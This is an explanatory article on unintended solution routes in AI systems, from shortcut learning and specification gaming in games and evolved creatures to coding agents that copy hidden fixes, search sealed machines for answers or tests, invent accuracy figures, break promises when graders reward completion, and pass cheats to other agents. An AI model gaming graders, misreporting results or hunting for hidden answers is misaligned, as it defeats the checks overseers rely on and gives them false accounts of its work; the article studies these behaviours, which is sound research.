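# Unintended solution routes in AI systems and their effects in public services

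## What an unintended solution route is

An unintended solution route is a way of scoring well on a specified task that the designers did not plan and would not accept. Most artificial intelligence in use today learns its methods from examples or by trial and error, and a method learned this way can earn a good score for a bad reason. Researchers have found such routes in game-playing programs, medical software and the tools that governments use to select benefit claims for investigation. In a game, the result may be only a curiosity, but in a hospital or welfare office, such a route may leave people without care or under suspicion while the score that the designers watch stays high.

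### Written rules and learned methods

For most of the history of computing, a program did what a programmer had written down, step by step. Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of this in 1843, in the long notes she added to her translation of a treatise on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. In Note G, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. She was partly guarding against hype, because she expected people first to overrate the machine and then, in disappointment, to undervalue it.

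Designers can set a learning system a task without knowing how to do it themselves. They choose the data, an objective (the quantity that training should raise or lower, such as a game score or an error rate) and a search procedure. The procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the objective improves, without anyone writing the method. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) traces how the field came to work this way from the late 1990s, after researchers had spent decades trying to write explicit rules for language and vision without producing a useful translation or vision system. People turn to learning where they cannot write the rules themselves, so they usually also lack a written rule to check the results against.

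The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the difficulty early. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He cited a draughts program that changed the weight it gave to features of the board according to its record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen.

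### Cows and camels

Suppose a team wants software that tells cows from camels in photographs. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The team collects 1,000 pictures and gives each one a label, which is the correct answer, "cow" or "camel". A classifier, in effect a very long adjustable formula, turns a picture's pixels into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "certainly a cow". During training, a program compares this number with the label, adjusts the formula slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next picture. After many passes through the pictures, the formula reproduces most of the labels.

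Cows mostly graze and camels mostly stand in deserts, so in this collection 95% of the cows have grass behind them and 95% of the camels have sand. A rule based on the animal's shape takes elaborate computation and, with this much data, gets 90% of the pictures right, while a far simpler rule based on the colour of the ground gets 95%. Training aims to reduce the error rate, so it favours the ground rule. The classifier again scores 95% on 200 pictures that the team held back from the same collection. A customer then sends in 100 new pictures, many from a coast where cows wander on the beach and from irrigated land where camels graze.

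| Pictures | Cows on grass / sand | Camels on grass / sand | Ground rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1,000) | 475 / 25 | 25 / 475 | 95% | 90% |
| Held-back test (200) | 95 / 5 | 5 / 95 | 95% | 90% |
| New pictures (100) | 10 / 40 | 40 / 10 | 20% | 90% |

The classifier now does much worse than a coin toss, although the software has not broken. The relation between animals and ground has changed. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift.

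A real network blends many cues rather than choosing between two simple rules, and the team could not identify those cues from the scores alone. The fall from 95% to 20% is good evidence that something other than the animal drove the answers. To establish that it was the ground, the team would have to change only the ground, for instance by pasting the same cow onto grass and onto sand and comparing the outputs.

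Public services often use a number of this kind as a risk score, which ranks people for attention, care or investigation. If an agency looking for cows sent an inspector wherever the output exceeded 0.5, 40 of its visits on the new pictures would be to camels. Each is a false positive, a case that the model flags but should not. Evaluators often measure the quality of a ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With ties counted as half, the ground rule has an AUROC of 0.95 on the held-back pictures and 0.20 on the new ones.

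*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers evidence that image classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Some rules fail even on the training data, and overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on held-back examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. A team therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution by testing on held-back pictures from the same collection, however many it has.

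Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It sorted new images with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position. At least three rules fitted the training images: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Shape is the correct rule only because people expect it to be, and they seldom think to state such an expectation, which is one reason designers miss these routes. The choice of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have relied on position.

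Animals also find unintended solutions. *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, describes rats in an Oxford laboratory that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which rats can barely see, but were actually smelling the paint.

### Three ways for a route to go wrong

**The reward can be gamed.** In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, actions that earn reward become more likely. What the system learns therefore depends on how its designers defined the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of learning the harder task of picking up the block and placing it, the arm learned to flip the red block over where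 it lay, which put the bottom face on top. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but designers can easily leave out one such condition.

Specification gaming is satisfying the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose. Reward hacking is a form of it in which the system exploits the reward or grading mechanism itself. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

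Wiener had illustrated the general problem with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a talisman for £200, and soon a man from the factory reports that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener wrote in his later book *God and Golem, Inc.* that this kind of magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

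**Shortcut learning** means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the thing of interest. The cow classifier did this because its training examples were unrepresentative. Wiener's story does not quite fit this case, since the team asked for the right thing and every label was correct. Usage varies, and Geirhos and colleagues also apply the term to reward hacking.

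**The label can stand for the wrong thing.** Designers often cannot record what they care about, so they record a measurable proxy instead. The standard case in Cristianini's chapter is the recommender system, whose designers want to know whether users are satisfied but count clicks. People also click on things they cannot resist and would not endorse on reflection, and the system cannot distinguish those clicks from ones that reflect a preference. In the farm example, suppose a veterinary service wants to find sick cows and labels as sick every cow whose owner has paid for treatment. A model could reproduce those labels perfectly, on beaches and pastures alike, and still miss the sick cows of owners who cannot pay.

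New pictures would not expose that mistake, because they would carry the same faulty label. Somebody has to compare the label with an independent measure of sickness. Using the model can also make the fault worse. If the service examines only the cows that the model flags, and later trains the model on the results, the sick cows it missed will be counted as healthy. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data that designers later train it on and so reinforce the earlier pattern.

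### Unexpected routes that people welcome

Sometimes the best thing a system produces is a method that nobody planned. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. It had learned first from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's co-founder recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

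Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The learning procedure doesn't distinguish them either, since it raised the score in both cases. The difference is whether people would endorse the method once they saw it. Anyone who wanted stacked blocks would reject the flip. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win under the rules of Go, and Move 37 helped it do so.

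Endorsement can take time, as the commentators' first reaction suggests. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a later Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also departed earlier from familiar sequences. Memorising the program's moves cannot fully explain the rise, because it also appeared in the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found only a modest, short-lived disturbance in players'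 opening moves. Professionals seem to have taken from the programs what they judged sound, without radically changing how they begin a game.

Asking whether people endorse a system's method is a limited test of whether the route was unintended. People can only judge a method they can see, and often only the scores are visible. The answer also depends on who is asked, since an agency may accept a rule that the people it ranks would reject. Harm does not prove that a system found an unintended route either, because software can hurt people by doing exactly what officials wanted. In that case, the fault lies with the officials, the rules or the law.

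### Cristianini's two shortcuts

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, brought these ideas together in a book for general readers, *The Shortcut: Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us* (2023). Three of its chapters treat a shortcut as something that a machine does. *Lady Lovelace Was Wrong* covers the history from Note G to Move 37 and argues that machines can now learn to do things that people can neither do nor understand. *Unintended Behaviour* applies Wiener's talisman to the statistical scoring of individuals. *The Glitch* describes agents that exploit features of their environment unknown to their makers, such as a program that ran up points through a software bug in the arcade game Q*bert.

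*To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023) also uses "shortcut" for three choices people made in developing modern AI. Researchers relied on statistical patterns and gave up trying to understand the phenomenon itself. They harvested data from the web because creating it for the purpose would have been expensive. They also inferred what users wanted from their behavior. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he sums up the attitude as "knowing what to do, and not knowing why".

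A learned shortcut is a property of one trained system that a suitable test may reveal, whereas a design shortcut is a decision that somebody made and can be asked to defend. Cristianini partly defends design shortcuts. He thinks that without the first, researchers would still be struggling to write rules that tell a cat from a dog. But design shortcuts make learned ones more likely. Photographs that people took for their own reasons tend to show cows on grass, and clicks are easy to collect whether or not they measure satisfaction. Cristianini calls the burden of reworking such systems later "ethical debt". Reworking them could mean using data of certified origin, feedback that users give knowingly and, in some fields, less accurate models whose decisions people can follow.

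## Game programs and simulated creatures that found loopholes

In 2017 three researchers at the University of Freiburg trained networks to play eight games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. OpenAI had recently shown that a specialised form of evolutionary search could compete with reinforcement learning on such games, and the researchers wanted to know whether a much simpler method from the 1970s would do as well. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported in *Back to Basics* that it did. They had not been looking for loopholes, but they also reported that one of their networks had scored close to a million points in Q\*bert through a bug, which Cristianini discusses in *The Shortcut*.

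The game players and evolved creatures in this section are older examples of a problem that language models raise today when they exploit their graders. The older cases are easier to follow because the task is small and anyone can watch what the program did.

### How an evolution strategy works

The Freiburg player was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. It took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave each joystick movement a value. The program then made the movement with the highest value. The numbers were random at first, so the play was poor. An evolution strategy improves them in rounds:

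1. The program makes 798 copies of the network and adds a little random noise to every number in each copy.
2. Each copy plays one game, until it has lost all its lives or made 25,000 decisions.
3. The program ranks the copies by their points.
4. It averages the random changes in the 50 best copies, giving more weight to the higher ranks, and adds the result to the original network.
5. It throws the copies away and starts again from the new network.

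The new network is θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀). Here θ is the list of the old network's numbers, εᵢ is the noise in the copy ranked i-th, σ sets the size of the changes, and the weight wᵢ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i). The best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate which actions led to the reward. An evolution strategy uses only the total reward at the end of the game, so any change that raises the total tends to survive, whatever the reason. It also tests many changes, playing 798,000 games over a thousand rounds.

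Two of the researchers' decisions affected what the search could find. They let a game continue after a lost life to allow strategies that span several lives. They also left the game's points as they were, whereas other researchers often cap each reward, so events worth many points strongly influenced the search. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. Many networks learned less clever strategies. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died for lack of oxygen. This strategy scored far better than random play, and the search seldom found a better one.

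### Two tricks in Q\*bert

Q\*bert is a creature that hops around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when he lands on it, and the player must change them all before an enemy catches him. The relevant enemy is Coily, a purple spring that chases him.

One network collected some points and then stopped working on the level. Instead, it repeatedly let Coily come close and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points. Accounts differ on how the network could keep doing this. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, it lost a life with each jump and gained a new one from the points for Coily. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, says instead that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug. Players' experience supports the second account.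 The hobbyist website Atari Compendium lists an almost identical jump off the other side of the pyramid, which loses no life, and credits it to a player named Tom E. Swingle.

In the higher-scoring trick, the network completed the first level and then kept jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the score rose rapidly until time ran out. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record for a learning program at around 24,000, and note that the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times.

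For each method, the Freiburg team trained three networks on the game and had each network play 30 test games. The average scores were as follows.

| Network | Basic evolution strategy | OpenAI's method, as rebuilt in Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Second | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Third | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network scored low in 22 of the 30 tests, although only the starting conditions differed, so its average of 263,242 does not represent a typical game. Eight games of nearly a million points each would account for almost all of that average. The researchers found both tricks by watching the networks play and did not examine the networks' inner workings. The many failures suggest that this network had settled into a sequence of moves that sometimes triggered the bug, but had no reliable way to trigger it.

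### Why nobody had explained the bug

The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have discovered the AI's tricks. It also quoted Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade original. Davis thought the behaviour looked wrong, but he did not know the code of the Atari version, which was a separate program. His surprise is therefore weak evidence of what that version's programmers knew.

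Some players had already come across the bug. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for owners of old consoles, one member remembered occasionally triggering it by moving the joystick while the game was still adding up the end-of-level bonus. As far as he could tell, Coily also had to be on the board. He was trying to get a quick start on the next level, but he usually fell off the pyramid and died, and he never noticed the extra points. People play to finish levels, so they have little reason to keep jumping after one ends, but the search kept any behavior that scored points.

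Other members suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console on a modern computer. A player named Glen Sampson ruled this out within about a month by repeating the trick on a real console. He followed the network's moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then jumped.

The cause remains uncertain. In a second thread, started by LS650 (2018), a member proposed in 2020 that the game stores the level-ending timer in memory directly after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions, one for each row. If Coily slipped one row too far down, the game would keep overwriting the timer with his position, so the timer would never reach zero. The member called this a theory and had not yet checked it against the memory of a running game.

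### The boat that circled

This kind of result can occur without a bug. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and used it as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent.

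The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more than human players on average. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought it raced very well, but a few seconds of video are enough to show that it didn't.

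Krakovna and colleagues use the boat to explain reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. The extra rewards make learning easier, but they can change which behaviour earns the most. Shaping avoids this if it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent only for the change in value from one position to the next. (If future rewards count for less, the formula must discount the new value too.) If a boat earned 10 points for moving a tenth of the way round the course and lost 10 for drifting back, a full circle in the lagoon would earn nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points from the targets on every circuit and never lost any.

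### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores for each brick removed. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe how DeepMind's deep Q-network learned the game from the screen, the available actions and the score. The network estimates the future reward from each action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. It learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back. The strategy appeared after about 600 episodes, according to *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, an article in Discover.

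Seeing the tunnel is much easier than working out what the network had learned. Kumaran and Hassabis called the strategy "surprisingly far-sighted". *Graying the black box* (2016) grouped the internal states of a network of this type and found a two-stage policy of carving a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, and described a "tunneling mode" that switched on within a single frame.

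Experiments that changed the board suggest that trained players used a less flexible strategy than deliberately aiming for a tunnel. In *ToyBox* (2018), researchers gave players a wall with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and repeated the test for every brick. A player that understood tunnels should have aimed at the remaining brick wherever it was. Instead, the players sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. One preferred the right side, and another, trained for longer, preferred the centre column. A follow-up, *Toybox* (2019), found the same. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) moved the tunnel sideways, and the bright patch on the saliency map did not move with it, so the map was not good evidence that the network was aiming at the tunnel. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), a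 player that scored over 400 on the normal game scored at most 3 on slightly altered versions with the same dynamics.

These teams trained their own players, so their results do not establish what DeepMind's network was doing in 2015. But they show that a habit of hitting the ball to one spot can look like a plan. The habit is enough to dig a tunnel on the standard board, which was the only one the players had to master.

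### Creatures, programs and a circuit

Digital evolution, in which programs breed and mutate candidate solutions, had produced such surprises long before. Lehman and colleagues collected examples from the researchers involved. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk or slither. He rewarded them for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The first successful creatures were tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting to gain extra distance. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

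A later researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted simulated creatures that jumped, so he measured the highest point that each creature's centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were motionless towers, so he instead measured how far the block that had started nearest the ground rose above it. When the scores of some very tall creatures improved almost tenfold, he looked at the simulation. Each creature had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first, and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

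GenProg, a program that evolved fixes for faulty code, also found loopholes. It scored each candidate fix by the number of tests the code passed. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and its competitors received full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading the winning programs, which were still obviously broken.

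Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on real hardware, using a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. The circuit's task was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Thompson then switched off the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but performance fell. The circuit evidently relied in part on subtle electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts. It also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Human designers normally treat all of these as interference and try to keep them out of a circuit, but the evolutionary search had no such rule. It tested every candidate on the physical chip and kept what worked.

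### Which routes people would welcome

The Breakout tunnel is easy to accept because it breaks no rule, clears bricks quickly, and is what a good human player does. People would also welcome the gait of a six-legged robot in Lehman and colleagues' collection. Its designers wanted a range of gaits so that the robot could cope with broken legs, and they used a search to find the fastest one for every combination of foot contact. They thought that walking with no foot on the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The gait is odd, but it serves the designers' purpose because a robot with damaged feet can use it.

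The falling creatures and the circling boat fail this test because nobody who wanted a walker or a racer could use them. For Thompson's circuit, the result depends on who is judging. A manufacturer would reject a part that works only on one chip at one temperature, but a researcher may value it as a discovery about what circuits can do.

The Q\*bert bug divides opinion for another reason. Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed it among their contributions, as a novel solution with an unprecedented score. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this can be reasonable, because an exploit is a good sign if the game exists to test how well an algorithm raises a given number. But in that case a high score is poor evidence of skill at the game as people understand it. Including the score of 263,242 in a table of playing strength would mislead readers in the same way as the boat's 20 percent.

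### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Stories like these don't show how often programs find loopholes, because people retell the funny ones and nobody counts the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, from older lists and from other researchers. Neither collection reports how many runs it was drawn from. Lehman and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step.

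Selective reporting also hides cases of cheating, because researchers who find that a creature is cheating usually correct the reward, run the experiment again and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues give this as a main reason why the stories had circulated by word of mouth for so long. The number of cases lost this way is unknown, as is the number of uneventful runs.

In the Freiburg study's main comparison, the basic method produced 24 networks, three for each of eight games. One of them had an average score that only the blinking cubes can explain, which shows how a rare route can dominate an average. This small sample is weak evidence about other games or methods and no evidence about hospitals.

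One good case can be enough to refute an assumption or confirm a bug. A single boat in a lagoon refutes the assumption that a high score in CoastRunners means a good race, and Sampson's console shows that the Q\*bert bug was real. Measuring how often agents exploit faults requires experiments designed for that purpose. *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) provides four environments with misspecified rewards: traffic control, the response to COVID, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. Researchers can train many agents in them and count how many exploit the fault. Because somebody chose the faults, the count doesn't show how often designers make such mistakes in ordinary work. Finding that out requires studying the designers, which Booth, Knox and colleagues have begun to do. They describe experts who typically arrive at a reward by ad hoc trial and error.

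## Coding agents that look for the answer instead of solving the task

A coding agent is a language model that can read, write and run programs on a computer. These agents provide much better evidence than the older anecdotes about games and evolved creatures, because researchers can give many models the same tasks, grade the results automatically and record every step. In many of these records, the agent stops working on the problem and searches for someone else's answer. Researchers usually call this behaviour cheating, without assuming that the agent has anything like intent.

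### How a coding agent earns its reward

The language model only takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software called the harness sends it the task and a list of tools. If the model's reply calls a tool, such as a file search, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

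Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers usually build training tasks from the history of public software projects. They pick a problem that programmers reported and later fixed. They then reset the project's repository, which stores its files and their past versions, to a version from before the fix. The agent gets the old code and the problem report. The developers keep back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. When the agent finishes, a grader runs these tests, and the agent earns its reward if they pass.

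Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct repair, and the tests cannot detect where the repair came from. The arithmetic of one common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows what follows. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives the score

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an invented example, two attempts out of eight work out the repair, one copies the original programmers' fix, and five fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each pass scores +1.29 and each failure scores −0.77, so training reinforces the copy as much as each of the two real repairs.

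On a harder task, all seven honest attempts might fail while the copy passes. The copy's score then rises to +2.65, so training reinforces copying most strongly on tasks the model cannot yet solve.

Resetting a repository to an old version does not delete the newer versions from storage, so a carelessly built coding task contains the fix that the agent is supposed to work out. Copying that fix is usually called reward hacking, although the agent does not tamper with the grader. Outside training, people might welcome the copy, since a programmer who finds and applies a published fix has done the job well. Developers object because they want to teach or measure the ability to work out a fix, and copying one neither builds nor demonstrates that ability.

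### Searching when there was nothing to find

METR, an organisation that evaluates new AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's test of whether instructions reduce this behaviour. With the original prompt, 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% with an appeal to the needs of Alzheimer's researchers. Rogero does not give the number of attempts, so the differences between prompts may be due to chance, but most attempts involved reward hacking under every wording.

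A year later, the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public set of coding tasks. According to Rogero, the auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

Gui removed the agents' access to existing solutions and observed what they did. The agents worked on a sealed machine without a network connection, and Gui had deleted all later versions of the code from the repositories. The 20 tasks came from the Linux operating system kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, all large open-source projects, and none belonged to a public benchmark. Gui ran eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and gave each model three attempts at every task. The agents could read files but not change them, and had to answer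 with a plan for the repair.

Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Agents typically tried to solve the task themselves first. When they got stuck, they looked for later versions of the project, then searched deeper in the repository's storage, and finally searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. More models tended to search when the task was harder. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting an email address in a file header and adding a missing file-type label.

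Some agents searched for an existing answer even though they could solve the task themselves. In one run, an agent using a GLM model recalled in its written reasoning that the project had since fixed the bug, and it tried to download the fix. When every attempt failed, it worked out a repair by analysing the code.

Gui's results do not measure how often agents do this in ordinary work, because Gui selected tasks hard enough to provoke it. The results also pool the three attempts, so a model that searched once looks the same as one that searched every time. The agents could not edit or run the code, which left them fewer legitimate ways to make progress and may have encouraged searching. Some searches are ambiguous. One task was to fix a fault in how FFmpeg finds other software during installation, and Gui accepts that looking through installed packages was a reasonable part of the fix.

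That ambiguous search was the only one recorded for Claude Opus 4.8. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but this is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8. The two findings are consistent if the model uses an answer that is easily available but does not search for one on a sealed machine. In that case, Anthropic has reduced the behaviour but not eliminated it.

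### Cheating when an honest solution exists

To test whether agents cheat only when they are stuck, researchers need tasks that agents can solve properly but that also offer a shortcut. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built such tasks from everyday data processing, log analysis and performance work, and tested 13 models on them. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. One program checked whether the final answer was correct, and another searched the record of each run for signs of a shortcut, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 runs that the second program had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three false positives and no missed cases.

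Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a prediction model and measure its accuracy, but it submitted plausible accuracy figures it had invented. Its written reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes, and many of these rationales presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

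The benchmark's most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which started from the same pretrained network. Developers trained V3 further mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Each model faced 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, or 180 tasks if every task in a chain counts separately. On that count, the cheating rates correspond to 1 episode for V3 (0.6%) and 25 for R1-Zero. This gap is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause because the models' entire later training differed.

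Simple changes to the environment, such as removing files the agent did not need, cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still solved just as many tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not carry over to difficult ones. All 13 models are at least a year old, and several are much older.

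### Acting on what the grader rewards

A model that aims for a correct repair will usually produce the same code as one that aims for the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The study is joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

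The researchers wrote two sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copy trained on the first set is more likely to break the promise, then what the model has learned about the grader affects what it does. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

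The researchers applied the method to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. The table shows the share of attempts, out of about 300, in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
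| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it was given any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A model like this can behave well as long as it has learned that good behaviour is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar upward trend in ordinary coding choices, such as choosing between two equivalent styles, when they made the grader's preference conflict with that of users or developers.

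The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in its normal form and 86 in a form that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Training in one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

This experiment is stronger evidence than an agent's written reasoning because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. It does not locate a belief inside the network, where "belief" means something the model learned from documents that changes its behaviour. In a separate set of tests, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without stating a reason. The released o3 had further training, so these percentages do not describe the product customers used.

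### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly divide a programming job among several agents that read each other's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University studied whether one agent's cheating can spread to the others. They first used reinforcement learning to train small open models with a grader that had three known weaknesses, which the models learned to exploit. They then gave other agents programs written by one of these models as examples to consult while solving different tasks. They counted a new program as a cheat only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

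The table shows how often some of the receiving models cheated after seeing 3, 5 or 10 programs from a small Qwen model.

| Receiving model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
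| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The form of the cheat in the examples also affected how often the receiving models cheated. The Qwen model's cheats looked like ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse. When the examples came from a small Gemma model, whose cheat looked out of place, no receiving model cheated more than 28% of the time.

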